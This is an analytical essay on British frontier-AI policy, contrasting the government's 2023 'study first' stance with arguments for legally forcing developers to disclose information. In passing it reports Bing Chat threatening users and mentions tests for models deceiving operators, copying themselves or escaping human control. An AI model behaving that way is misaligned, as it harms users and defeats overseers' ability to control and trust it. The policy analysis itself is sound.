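# Information-forcing regulation as a reply to the case for studying frontier AI before legislating

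## Britain's 2023 decision to study frontier AI before legislating

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. In October 2023 the British government chose to study this technology before writing binding rules for it. Rishi Sunak said in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Critics have since replied that a government cannot understand frontier AI unless the law lets it demand information from the companies that make it. In December 2026 Britain had still not settled whether learning or legislating should come first.

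### What developers know and governments do not

The working definition in the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In 2023 that mostly meant large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was powerful but too narrow to count. The models that meet the definition change as the technology advances, so anyone drafting a law for frontier AI is partly drafting it for models that do not exist yet.

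Some things about these models are unknown even to their developers, who specify a learning process but cannot interpret the hundreds of billions of numbers it produces. The UK government called the models "black boxes" to the people who build them. Developers cannot reliably predict which new abilities a larger model will have, and users often find abilities that pre-release tests missed.

Developers know other things that governments do not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, separate this problem from the scientific one and argue that it would remain even if the science were complete. A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Economists call this situation, in which one side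 knows much more than the other, an information asymmetry. Outsiders cannot close the gap by building a rival model to study, because a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the secrecy has legitimate purposes, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data.

In early 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that occasionally turned aggressive and threatened its users. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain that Microsoft patched the fault but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. People inside the company presumably learned a good deal about what had gone wrong, while outside researchers had to guess.

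An outsider needs model access, meaning permission to test a model, to do better than guess. Access can range from ordinary use to versions without safeguards and the company's internal records. If a government asks for access, it gets a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces, and a company that breaks it risks embarrassment. To compel access, the government needs a statutory power, which is granted by an Act of Parliament and can be enforced in court.

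Both approaches had backers in Britain on 2 November 2023. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement, describes this undertaking as a "shared ambition". The same day the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised to force firms to report before training models above a certain capability threshold and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). The tests might have been identical under either scheme, with the difference showing only if a company refused to cooperate.

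### The speech of 26 October 2023

Sunak had set out his position a week earlier at the Royal Society in London. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, help criminals with fraud and cyber-attacks and, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, escape human control altogether. He said the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. Even they did not always fully understand what their models might become capable of, and they had incentives to build the best models fastest. He argued that the country should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

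Sunak did not announce a bill, and he gave two reasons. As a matter of principle, his government would always presume in favour of encouraging innovation. He also questioned how it could write laws for something not yet understood. Instead of a law, he offered expertise inside government. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine and test new types of AI to find out what each model could do. He said the companies had already "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models".

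Sunak did not lay this out as a formal argument, but it can bear the treatment. The view that government should understand frontier AI before it writes binding rules for it, the study-first argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. A law on frontier AI makes sense only if the people writing it understand what the models can do and what risks they carry.
2. The government does not yet understand these things well enough.
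3. The government can gain that understanding without new legal powers, by hiring experts and testing the models that companies agree to share.
4. Legislating now would do more harm than waiting while the government learns.
5. Therefore the government should study frontier AI first and write binding rules for it afterwards.

Premises 1 and 2 come directly from Sunak's question, and premise 4 relies on his presumption in favour of innovation. He defended premise 3 least. He pointed to access that companies had already granted, which is evidence of little more than their goodwill in October 2023. The premise also fits poorly with the first half of his speech. If commercial pressure makes companies unreliable judges of their own models, it might also make them unreliable suppliers of evidence to others.

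The case for waiting is still serious. Some governments decide which models need extra precautions by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may make such thresholds less effective. If Parliament had legislated a training-compute threshold in 2023, it would have measured only part of what mattered. But Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Premise 4 depends on an uncertain judgement about which of those mistakes is worse.

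### Binding rules, but later

By the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak had conceded that Britain's approach was temporary. In his closing statement, the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that only the companies were testing their models and added, "That must change." He announced that governments and companies would test new models together before release, and that the companies had agreed to deepen Britain's access to their models. The new institute would try to have its evaluations ready before the next generation of models came out the following year.

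Reporters asked Rishi Sunak whether a non-binding deal was enough. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he replied that legislation takes time, that the government needed to move faster, and that "you need to know exactly what you're legislating for". He granted that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", and said they should rest on the evidence that Britain's own testing would produce.

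Sunak wanted to study frontier AI before regulating it, and did not argue that it should stay free of regulation. But he did not set a date for legislating in either speech, or name a finding that would count as enough understanding. Without such a stopping rule, a government can keep saying indefinitely that it is still learning. His point about speed also supports more than one response. If a law takes years to pass while models improve every month, that is a reason both to rely on quick voluntary deals now and to start drafting early.

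### An institute without powers

The government gave the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the job of supplying the missing understanding. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document that technology secretary Michelle Donelan presented to Parliament in November 2023, set AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

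The plan had a clear order. AISI's staff would run evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The early ones would probably cover four areas:

- abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers
- harms to society such as manipulation and discrimination
- the strength of safeguards against misuse
- abilities that might let a system slip out of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

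Besides testing, AISI would research better evaluations and safer systems, and share its findings with policymakers, regulators, companies and other countries. The UK government called better understanding "the first step", which would then inform its regulatory framework. By funding and staffing AISI, the government acted on premise 3 of the study-first argument.

Ministers openly described the problems AISI was meant to fix. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. Developers had no clear channel for sharing information with government even when they wanted to. The document attributes the "large insight gaps" between industry and everyone else to technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns. All but the first are reasons for a company to withhold information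 it already has.

Yet the UK government gave AISI no power to compel companies to share information or provide access to their models. AISI "is not a regulator", it wrote. AISI would not certify any system as safe, set a pass mark for its evaluations, or be responsible for decisions to release a model. It would set up its channels for sharing information "on a voluntary basis". Its research would depend on access to frontier systems. The reason to expect that access was a pledge the leading companies had made to the earlier taskforce, and ministers said only that they would "seek" the same for AISI. Some of the planned tests of harm to society would use companies' usage data and incident reporting (telling an authority about harmful or dangerous events involving an AI system), but the document did not require anyone to supply either.

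The light touch had some logic, because ministers wanted AISI to act as a trusted go-between, and a body that cannot punish anyone may find it easier to win trust. Companies did give it access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their public release. They also note that three years after its founding AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model, and relied on goodwill. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed that month in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in Britain's arrangements.

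### Mittelstadt's objection and a different one

Critics objected to the Royal Society speech the same day. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) includes several of their objections, the most direct from Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute. He disputed premise 2, writing that the idea that we do not understand AI was "overly bleak" and ignored years of research into how it works and its social and ethical risks.

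Mittelstadt also attacked premise 1, saying that lawmakers can begin from values and need not wait for the technology to show them what is possible. The European Union's Data Protection Directive set rules for automated data processing in 1995, long before today's models. Laws against discrimination set out what society expects of people, whatever tools they use. He argued that a government that waits until the effects of AI are clear will only ever react to harms, and leaves the private sector as "the tail wagging the dog".

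For a large class of harms this seems right. Parliament can forbid lenders to turn people down because of their race without knowing whether a spreadsheet or a language model made the decision. The argument works less well for the dangers at the top of Sunak's list. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help build a biological weapon, but it is hard to find out whether a particular model can, and general research on how AI works will not settle that for a future model. Mittelstadt had worried that the summit would dwell on "far-fetched long-term risks" at the expense of near-term ones, so he and Sunak were to some extent talking about different dangers.

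Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer and another of the Oxford academics, wanted independent researchers to study the data on dangerous behaviour by driverless taxis in San Francisco. If the companies would not share it, he said, "there may be a need for regulation". On this reasoning, a lack of information is a reason to legislate rather than to wait. Tarassenko was talking about taxis, and only in passing, but his remark contains the basic idea of the information-forcing reply to Sunak.

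An information-forcing rule legally requires people to disclose information they hold or generate information they are able to produce. It might make a developer report accidents, hand over test results or let inspectors try out a model. Someone who makes the information-forcing reply can accept Sunak's premise 2 in full, which Mittelstadt would not. They dispute premise 3, the assumption that the government will learn what it needs while it waits.

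Casper and colleagues apply this to premise 1 by separating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Regulators need to know much more about an ingredient to ban it than to require a label. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents and commissioning outside risk assessments. By their count, Britain had only one of these in February 2025, AISI. Such measures cannot extract information that developers do not have, though a duty to run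 tests can make developers find some of it out.

Supporters of information-forcing regulation agree that the government knows too little about frontier AI to say what developers may build or release. But they argue that developers hold much of the missing information and can withhold it until a law obliges them to disclose, report and open their models to testing. On this view, such a law has to come before the understanding.

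## Why a regulator may need legal powers in order to learn

The case for passing such a law early assumes that developers will withhold information the government needs until they are required to disclose it. But a well-known result in economics suggests that they would disclose it voluntarily.

### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will do so even if no law requires it. For example, if three sellers have goods worth £9, £6 and £3 and all stay silent, buyers cannot tell the goods apart and will pay only the average, £6. The seller with the £9 good therefore proves its value. Buyers then know that the remaining goods are worth £6 and £3, and they offer £4.50, so the seller with the £6 good proves its value too. Buyers can then infer that the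 last good is worth £3, even if its seller stays silent.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for frontier AI, a government could assume the worst about any developer that withheld its test results, and developers with decent results would hurry to publish them.

But unravelling requires that developers can disclose without harming their own interests and that others can verify what they disclose. Usually neither condition holds. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer that reports its problems may give commercial secrets to competitors, damage its reputation or expose itself to lawsuits, with no assurance that its rivals will report theirs. Ministers admitted when they founded AISI that nobody outside the companies could check most of the companies' evaluations. A developer with a safe model then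 has trouble distinguishing itself from one that merely says its model is safe.

The audience also has to know that the developer has something to disclose. If the developer might never have run a particular test, its silence could mean a bad result or no result, and officials cannot safely assume a bad one.

Finally, a company has to lose something by staying silent. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers respond to silence by paying less. But many of the people a frontier model could harm are not customers and have no payment to withhold, and AISI cannot penalise a company that denies it access. Unravelling probably works well enough for qualities that customers value and can check for themselves, such as whether a model writes working code, but it is much less likely to bring out evidence about biological weapons.

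### Why an industry keeps quiet together

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) studies how regulators get information from companies that would rather not give it. It starts from the fact that one firm's disclosure can lead to rules for its whole industry, so every firm has an interest in the others staying quiet.

They model this as a game between two firms. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets 0, and if both talk they get 6 each. Neither gains by talking first, so the silence lasts as long as each firm trusts the other to keep it. In a second version, one of the firms would get 11 by talking alone, perhaps because the resulting rules would cost its rival more. That firm does best by talking, whether or not its rival talks. The rival can predict this, so it talks too, because it would otherwise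 get nothing.

A regulator can therefore look for a firm that has a reason to break with the rest of its industry, or try to give a firm such a reason. In the 1970s the aerosol industry opposed a ban on ozone-depleting propellants until S.C. Johnson, which had developed a water-based alternative twenty years earlier, announced that it would stop using them. A frontier developer that has already paid for thorough safety testing might welcome a law that required its rivals to do the same.

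### Putting a price on silence

The law can also change the payoffs directly by penalising concealment. Suppose a developer has found a serious fault in one of its models (the numbers here are invented). Disclosing the fault brings a benefit *b*, such as goodwill among officials, and a cost *c*, such as lawsuits and lost sales. A new law sets a penalty *F* for hiding it, and the government detects a hidden fault with probability *p*. The developer discloses if

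*b* + *pF* > *c*

Let *b* be 1 and *c* be 5. Without the law, the developer stays silent because 1 is less than 5. If the penalty is 30 and the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected penalty is 6. Adding this to *b* gives 7, which is more than 5, so the developer discloses. If the chance of detection is only 0.05, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and the sum to 2.5, so the developer stays silent. At that chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 80 for the developer to disclose.

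A disclosure duty does not enforce itself. A government that knows little about what happens inside AI companies will usually have a low chance of detecting violations (*p*), so the ignorance that motivates the law also weakens it. Inspections and outside audits raise *p*, as does protecting whistleblowers, whose interests may differ from their employer's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids nuclear facilities from firing employees who report violations to it.

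Lowering *c*, the cost of disclosure, may be cheaper. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which shield companies from liability arising from what they report. If such protection cut *c* in the example from 5 to 2, the developer would disclose even with a 5% chance of detection. The formula assumes that developers weigh only their expected costs, which is not true of some of them, and that they already know about the fault.

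A less direct method is the "penalty default", a term Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined in 1989 for a contract rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise, and that is deliberately unattractive to someone who holds information. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) explains the idea through Ayres and Gertner's main example, the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A miller sued a carrier for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court refused because the carrier had not known how much depended on the delivery. Under this rule, a miller who wants protection against such a loss has to tell the carrier about it in advance. Under the opposite rule, he could have kept quiet and left the carrier with a risk it didn't know about.

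Karkkainen finds the same structure in regulation. A harsh requirement applies unless a company offers an acceptable alternative, and to get the alternative approved, the company has to show what it knows and may have to find out more. His model case is California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986. Businesses must warn people whom they expose to listed carcinogens, unless they can show that a lifetime's exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people. Both the warning and the proof are hard to get right, and a mistake can cost up to $2,500 a day. But a state agency can set a numerical exposure limit, and any company that stays within it is safe from liability. Polluters therefore have an unusual reason to give the agency good data, and California has set nearly 300 such limits.

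For frontier AI, the equivalent might be a presumption against releasing a very capable model until its developer has shown it to be safe enough. This would extract information, but it would also amount to licensing, which goes far beyond a duty to disclose. Officials would need to understand the technology well enough to judge the developer's evidence, so Premise 1 of the study-first argument would fully apply.

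### Companies that would rather not find out

A duty to disclose is of little use if a company has deliberately avoided learning anything it would have to disclose. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that American environmental law naively assumed evidence of harm would emerge on its own. Drawing on earlier work by Mary Lyndon, she gives three reasons why manufacturers avoid researching the long-term safety of their products. The research is expensive and may be inconclusive. Customers cannot easily check safety claims, so they do not reward companies for making them. Research can also hurt a company more than it helps, because a good result never fully proves a product safe, while a bad one is very hard to recover from.

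The law often makes this worse, because regulators are more likely to fine or restrict a company that reports bad news than to reward it. Wagner calls the outcome an "ignorance equilibrium" and treats the ignorance as a burden that companies shift onto the public, much like pollution.

Some of this carries over to AI. If a model fails to help a tester plan a biological attack, it may lack the ability or the tester may have asked badly, but the developer will struggle to explain away a success. Unlike polluters, though, AI developers have an incentive to measure what their models can do, because they must do so to sell them. A model's skill at finding software flaws, for example, may worry a government but also helps sell the model. Developers therefore probably know a lot about their models' abilities and less about the harm those models do after release.

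A badly designed disclosure duty can leave regulators with less information. Kolt and colleagues warn that if developers must disclose the results of their safety tests, some may avoid running rigorous ones. Casper and colleagues describe companies avoiding written records for a similar reason, and quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect can be used against the company in court. They want the law to require documentation as well as disclosure, so that companies cannot protect themselves by keeping no records.

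"We don't understand frontier AI" can therefore mean at least three different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What the government lacks | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the developer already knows | A poor result on an internal test, or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) | Duties to disclose and to report incidents, inspections, protection for whistleblowers |
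| Facts the developer could find out by testing | Whether a new model can help a novice break into a computer network | Duties to run tests and record the results, or to give a body such as AISI model access so that it can run them |
| Facts that nobody yet knows how to find out | Which abilities a much larger model will turn out to have | Research, and time |

Rishi Sunak's question about laws for something "we don't yet fully understand" did not separate what nobody knows from what developers know or could find out. His argument is strongest where nobody has the answer, because a law cannot make a company disclose findings that do not exist, and weakest where the developer already has the answer on file. Better testing methods turn some unanswerable questions into ones that a developer could answer in a week. Wagner complains that environmental law excused companies from helping to develop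 such methods and left regulators to struggle with them alone.

### What a government sees when reporting is optional

Voluntary reporting can also give a government a false picture, which may be worse than an incomplete one. In another invented example, AI companies have 100 incidents in a year, 80 minor and 20 severe. They report 60% of the minor ones, which are mildly embarrassing, and 10% of the severe ones, which could end in court. The government receives 48 reports of minor incidents and 2 of severe ones, and concludes that 4% of incidents are severe when the true share is 20%.

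More reports of the same kind would not correct the estimate. If twice as many companies took part and behaved in the same way, the government would have 100 reports and would still put the severe share at 4%, with more confidence. It could correct the figure if it knew the two reporting rates, but it would have to inspect some of the companies to learn them.

A duty to report only severe incidents would fix part of the problem. If it raised the reporting rate for those incidents from 10% to 90%, the government would hear about 18 of the 20, which is what it most needs to know. But it would calculate that 27% of incidents are severe, which is too high, because companies would still leave out many of the minor ones. To get the share right, the government needs companies to report severe and minor incidents at the same rate.

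The direction of the bias is an assumption. Some severe incidents are hard to hide, especially when the victims are outside the company, so a firm may report those promptly. The example fits best when a failure happens on a company's own computers or when outsiders cannot trace the harm to a model. It also fits near misses, which leave no victim to complain. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of AI harms, but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use and did not track near misses.

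### The argument reaches AI policy

Scholars had worked out most of this theory for factories and chemicals. According to the *California Law Review* article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, twenty years ago many in the field were calling information rules the "third wave" of environmental law. Not all of the writers who applied similar ideas to frontier AI concluded that governments must compel disclosure.

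Kolt and colleagues, three of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers report to government on how they build and use their models, on risks and incidents, and on their safeguards. Independent experts and other developers would see the safety information but not the commercially sensitive material. Developers would receive information from others only if they contributed their own, which raises *b* in the formula above. The scheme could be voluntary, with anonymised reports and perhaps a deposit refunded to companies that took part in good faith, or it could rely on law, with safe harbours, funding for government expertise and penalties for misreporting. They thought developers could begin voluntarily.

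The paper is now partly out of date. It dates from when an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report on very large models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their attempts to make the models misbehave. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Casper and colleagues took a harder line the following month. They compared seven jurisdictions and credited the European Union with nine of their fifteen evidence-producing measures in full and another five in part. Britain got credit for only one, AISI, which put it level with Canada. Its "no" for whistleblower protection seems a little harsh, because British employment law has protected workers who report certain dangers since the late 1990s, although Parliament did not have AI in mind. Apart from that entry, the table shows how heavily Britain was relying on AISI.

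The proposals Casper and colleagues criticized include *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers. It called for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues found its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, "unworkably vague". They also noted that it recommended model registries, incident reporting and monitoring without giving regulators any particular role in them. Both groups wanted more evidence and differed mainly over whether the law should make companies supply it. Later in 2025, all seventeen researchers and three more published a successor in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. The criticisms here concern only the earlier essay.

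In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a compromise between regulating AI now and studying it first. They think AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a decade or so. Since nobody knows how that will go, they want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while acquiring the means to regulate competently later. Those means are powers to gather information, reporting duties, whistleblower protection and the capacity to test models before release, under both voluntary and mandatory schemes. They argue that such capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late.

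They also say that their proposals would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies". Casper and colleagues are similarly unconcerned about the burden of making developers register large models. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. If disclosure burdened companies so little, they would have little reason to resist it and the government would have little reason to compel it. The paperwork may well be cheap, but the information disclosed can lead to lawsuits, lost sales and stricter rules, which a company will count as costs even if the public sees them as the purpose of disclosure.

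### Knowing what to ask

Defenders of the study-first argument can reply, with good reason, that a government needs some of the understanding it lacks before it can know what information to demand. If so, legal powers cannot come first either.

Coglianese and colleagues provide some of the best support for this objection, although they were not writing about AI. They point out that an agency with the power to compel still has to choose its questions. Companies can contest a demand for a long time, and when they comply they tend to hand over only what the agency requested. A cooperative source will answer follow-up questions and explain the background. On this view, a friendly institute could learn more from an afternoon with a company's engineers than a regulator would from a stack of statutory forms. Legislators also sometimes miss what matters. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts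 of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the class of general-purpose models that includes those behind ChatGPT.

The usual reply is that a broad duty leaves the company to work out what is relevant. Parliament can require a developer to report serious incidents, or to hand over the results of any safety tests it has run, without knowing what will go wrong with a model. Officials can make their questions more precise as the answers come in. Kolt and colleagues expect governments to keep adjusting their response as testing and reporting practices change, and Winter and Bullock want definitions that officials can update faster than Parliament or Congress can amend a statute.

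Tips can also help a regulator decide what to ask. In 2003 a whistleblower told New York's attorney general about improper trading in mutual funds, and tips like this one helped the federal regulator decide which records to order the funds to produce.

Broad duties also have drawbacks. The Biden order called for "information, reports, or records" on the training of large models but did not specify what they should contain. Under such wording, a nervous company may send officials more documents than they can use, while an uncooperative one sends as little as it can defend. It is also unfair to fine a company for breaching a duty whose meaning nobody could have worked out beforehand. And the government needs technical staff who can understand the information it receives, like those Sunak was hiring for AISI.

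The objection is a strong argument against a long, detailed questionnaire drafted in 2023. It also shows that legal powers are of limited use to a government without experts. But the need to hire experts would not justify delaying those powers unless the government also had to wait for them to finish their research. Writing a duty to report serious incidents would have required very little study.

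### Is compulsion necessary, or does it only help?

Some people who make the information-forcing reply mean that compulsion is necessary, because a government relying on goodwill will not learn enough about frontier AI to govern it. Others make the weaker claim that legal powers will help a government learn more, or learn it sooner or more reliably.

The strong claim is hard to defend as a general rule. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to build a case for regulating tobacco without a general power to demand documents. Its chemists tested cigarettes almost around the clock for added nicotine and found nothing useful. Its investigators then persuaded industry insiders to talk by promising them confidentiality. One confirmed that companies had the technology to make nicotine-free tobacco, a fact the industry had strong reason to hide.

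The FDA learned what it needed without compelling anyone, which counts against the strong claim. But it did so only after expert study from the outside had failed, which is a problem for premise 3 of the study-first argument. The informants also weren't volunteering on behalf of their companies, as AI developers do when they let AISI test a model.

Compulsion can also hinder learning. Coglianese and colleagues found that regulators often do best through informal and fairly discreet dealings, because other firms may punish one that talks. They concluded that total transparency would make valuable information harder for regulators to obtain. If a law turned every conversation with AISI into a formal proceeding, companies might stop sharing some of what they now tell it voluntarily.

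The strong claim is easier to defend if it is limited to information that outsiders cannot reproduce and that would hurt every company or employee able to reveal it. They will not reliably volunteer such information, so a government that needs it will need some way to compel it. How much of the important information about frontier AI fits this description is an empirical question, and theory is little help in answering it.

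The weak claim is much easier to accept, because almost any legal power would help a government learn something, but it is not enough to justify a particular law. Supporters of that law also have to show that the extra information outweighs what is lost, including any tests that companies stop running and any information they stop sharing in confidence. Even then, a minister could agree that the powers would be useful and still prefer to take them later. Supporters therefore also need an argument about timing, such as Winter and Bullock's point that a government cannot build the capacity to regulate at short notice.

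## British calls for disclosure duties and ministers' answers, 2023 to summer 2026

In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how data and AI affect people, recommended a legal duty on AI developers to report to the government. This was one of eighteen recommendations in its report *Regulating AI in the UK*, published three months before Rishi Sunak explained in his Royal Society speech why he would not legislate. Over the next three years, think tanks, MPs and peers proposed versions of this duty to Conservative and Labour ministers, who gave several different answers.

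### A duty to report, proposed in July 2023

The duty would have applied to any developer of foundation models that operated in the UK or sold to British organisations. Developers would have had to tell the government when they began a large training run, so that officials had early warning of new abilities. They would also have had to give it their in-house audit results, data about their supply chains and access to their training data. The institute did not want to limit the duty to frontier models, because it thought the term was hard to define and its meaning was likely to change.

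The institute wanted reporting for two reasons. The government depended largely on industry for its picture of where AI was going, and reporting would give officials more "visibility and understanding". It would also help regulators enforce existing laws, such as those on data protection and copyright, against companies whose models and data they could not inspect. In 2023 the institute gave these two aims, learning and control, roughly equal weight.

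The institute was more tentative about incident reporting. It cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% of whom agreed that AI companies should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. But it suggested only piloting a national public record of AI harms, which would draw partly on reports regulators already received.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently promised the government early access to their models, and the institute proposed testing the reporting rules first through voluntary agreements or contracts while ministers prepared a law. It wanted ministers to set aside parliamentary time immediately because it is scarce. The government could begin learning through goodwill, as premise 3 of the study-first argument assumes, but it would draft the law while it learned rather than afterwards.

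### Viscount Camrose's reply

Viscount Camrose, Sunak's minister for AI, faced a similar demand a month after the speech, at a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records questions from the Bishop of Leeds, who had heard regulators say both that they could deal with whatever was coming and that they had no idea what was coming. He asked whether the government would support further measures, such as mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

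Camrose said the government had "no philosophical objection of any kind" to legislation, provided knowledge and evidence supported it. He said that evidence did not yet exist anywhere in the world for frontier AI, and Britain was investing heavily to acquire it. Like Sunak, he expected binding requirements eventually but gave no timetable.

The bishop then asked whether voluntary commitments were adequate. Camrose replied that the largest companies had all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models for evaluation. He said that trying things out this way would lead to smarter interventions later and "brings the industry with us".

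Finally the bishop asked what sanction there was for a company that declined. Camrose said such a company might already be breaking an existing rule. If not, its refusal would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate", and the government would need to move quickly. Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official who appeared with him, repeated Sunak's point that a law would take time, while AISI could get on with its work immediately.

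Camrose's answer about refusals is better than anything in Sunak's speeches because it gives the study-first argument some of the stopping rule it lacked. It also gives companies a reason to cooperate, since a refusal might bring on the law they would prefer to avoid. The threat of legislation works like the penalty *F* in the disclosure formula but doesn't require an Act of Parliament. It has the same weakness, because it depends on detection. Officials will notice a flat refusal, but they are less likely to notice that a company has left an awkward internal result out of its safety plan. Someone also has to count the refusals and decide how many justify legislation.

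The threat also meant little to companies that had made no promises. When the committee's chair asked about Chinese companies, Camrose said that none had joined Britain's testing arrangements. Most companies on the list were American, and the only exception he named was France's Mistral AI. A British law might also be hard to apply to a Chinese developer, though it could set conditions for doing business in Britain.

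In February 2024 the government shifted its position slightly. It would still not legislate until the time was right, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, but it would consider binding requirements for the companies developing the most powerful systems. It accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported warnings from the technology sector that the government's approach would not be enough without urgent new laws.

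### Spring 2024: MPs and campaigners respond to reports of refusals

Camrose's test seemed to apply by May 2024, when journalists were reporting that several developers had not given AISI the early access they had promised. Two groups drew different conclusions from this.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee mostly wanted the government to disclose more. It broadly agreed with leaving AI to existing regulators, but it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if those regulators turned out to lack the necessary powers. It asked ministers to publish the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, which might include a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to tell Parliament every quarter whether developments had met them. It also asked the government to disclose which models AISI had tested before release, name any developer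 that had refused access, and give the developer's reasons.

The committee mainly wanted control, since it worried that regulators had too little power and money to hold large developers to account. But its proposals would also have turned Camrose's remark into a workable policy, because Parliament would have known what counted as enough evidence and a company that refused AISI access would have faced bad publicity. Weeks before a general election, Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether AISI had tested all the models that companies had agreed to share, and got no reply.

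The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published the same month, went much further than the institute's plan of the previous year by calling for Parliament to give AISI and other regulators powers to compel access to models, training data and documents. The institute wrote that even when a company cooperated, AISI could usually only send prompts to a model and study the answers. It added that without seeing the training data, testers would find it very hard to judge whether a model had unforeseen dangerous abilities. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer lets AISI test one version of a model and then sells the public another.

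The institute put more weight on control than on these arguments about learning. It wanted regulators to have the power to block the release of models that seemed too unsafe, as medicines regulators can refuse a new drug, and called evaluations "meaningless" without that power.

This overstates the case. If AISI finds that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, the government can use that knowledge to protect its own networks, even if the model goes on sale the next day. Developers also sometimes fix what testers find. The overstatement probably made the institute's argument easier to dismiss, because it presented access and blocking as one package. A government has to judge how much danger is too much before it blocks a model, but not before it asks for test results. A minister could therefore turn down both for a reason that applied only to blocking.

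The institute's own research also makes compulsory access look a little less valuable. After interviewing dozens of specialists, it concluded that companies can game evaluations and that testing a model reveals little about the safety of the products built on it. If that is right, the government also needs to know what happens when people use those products.

### Incident reports, with no new law at first

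In *AI incident reporting*, a June 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, Shaffer Shane proposed incident reporting so that officials would no longer learn about new kinds of harm from the news. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. Authorities in aviation and medicine routinely collect and investigate incidents, but the technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of those involving AI.

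His case for a reporting system was mostly about learning. Officials would see how AI failed in real use and could investigate the causes. They might also spot early signs of larger problems, which AISI could include in its risk assessments. He also mentioned control, because the system would help the government respond quickly to a major incident.

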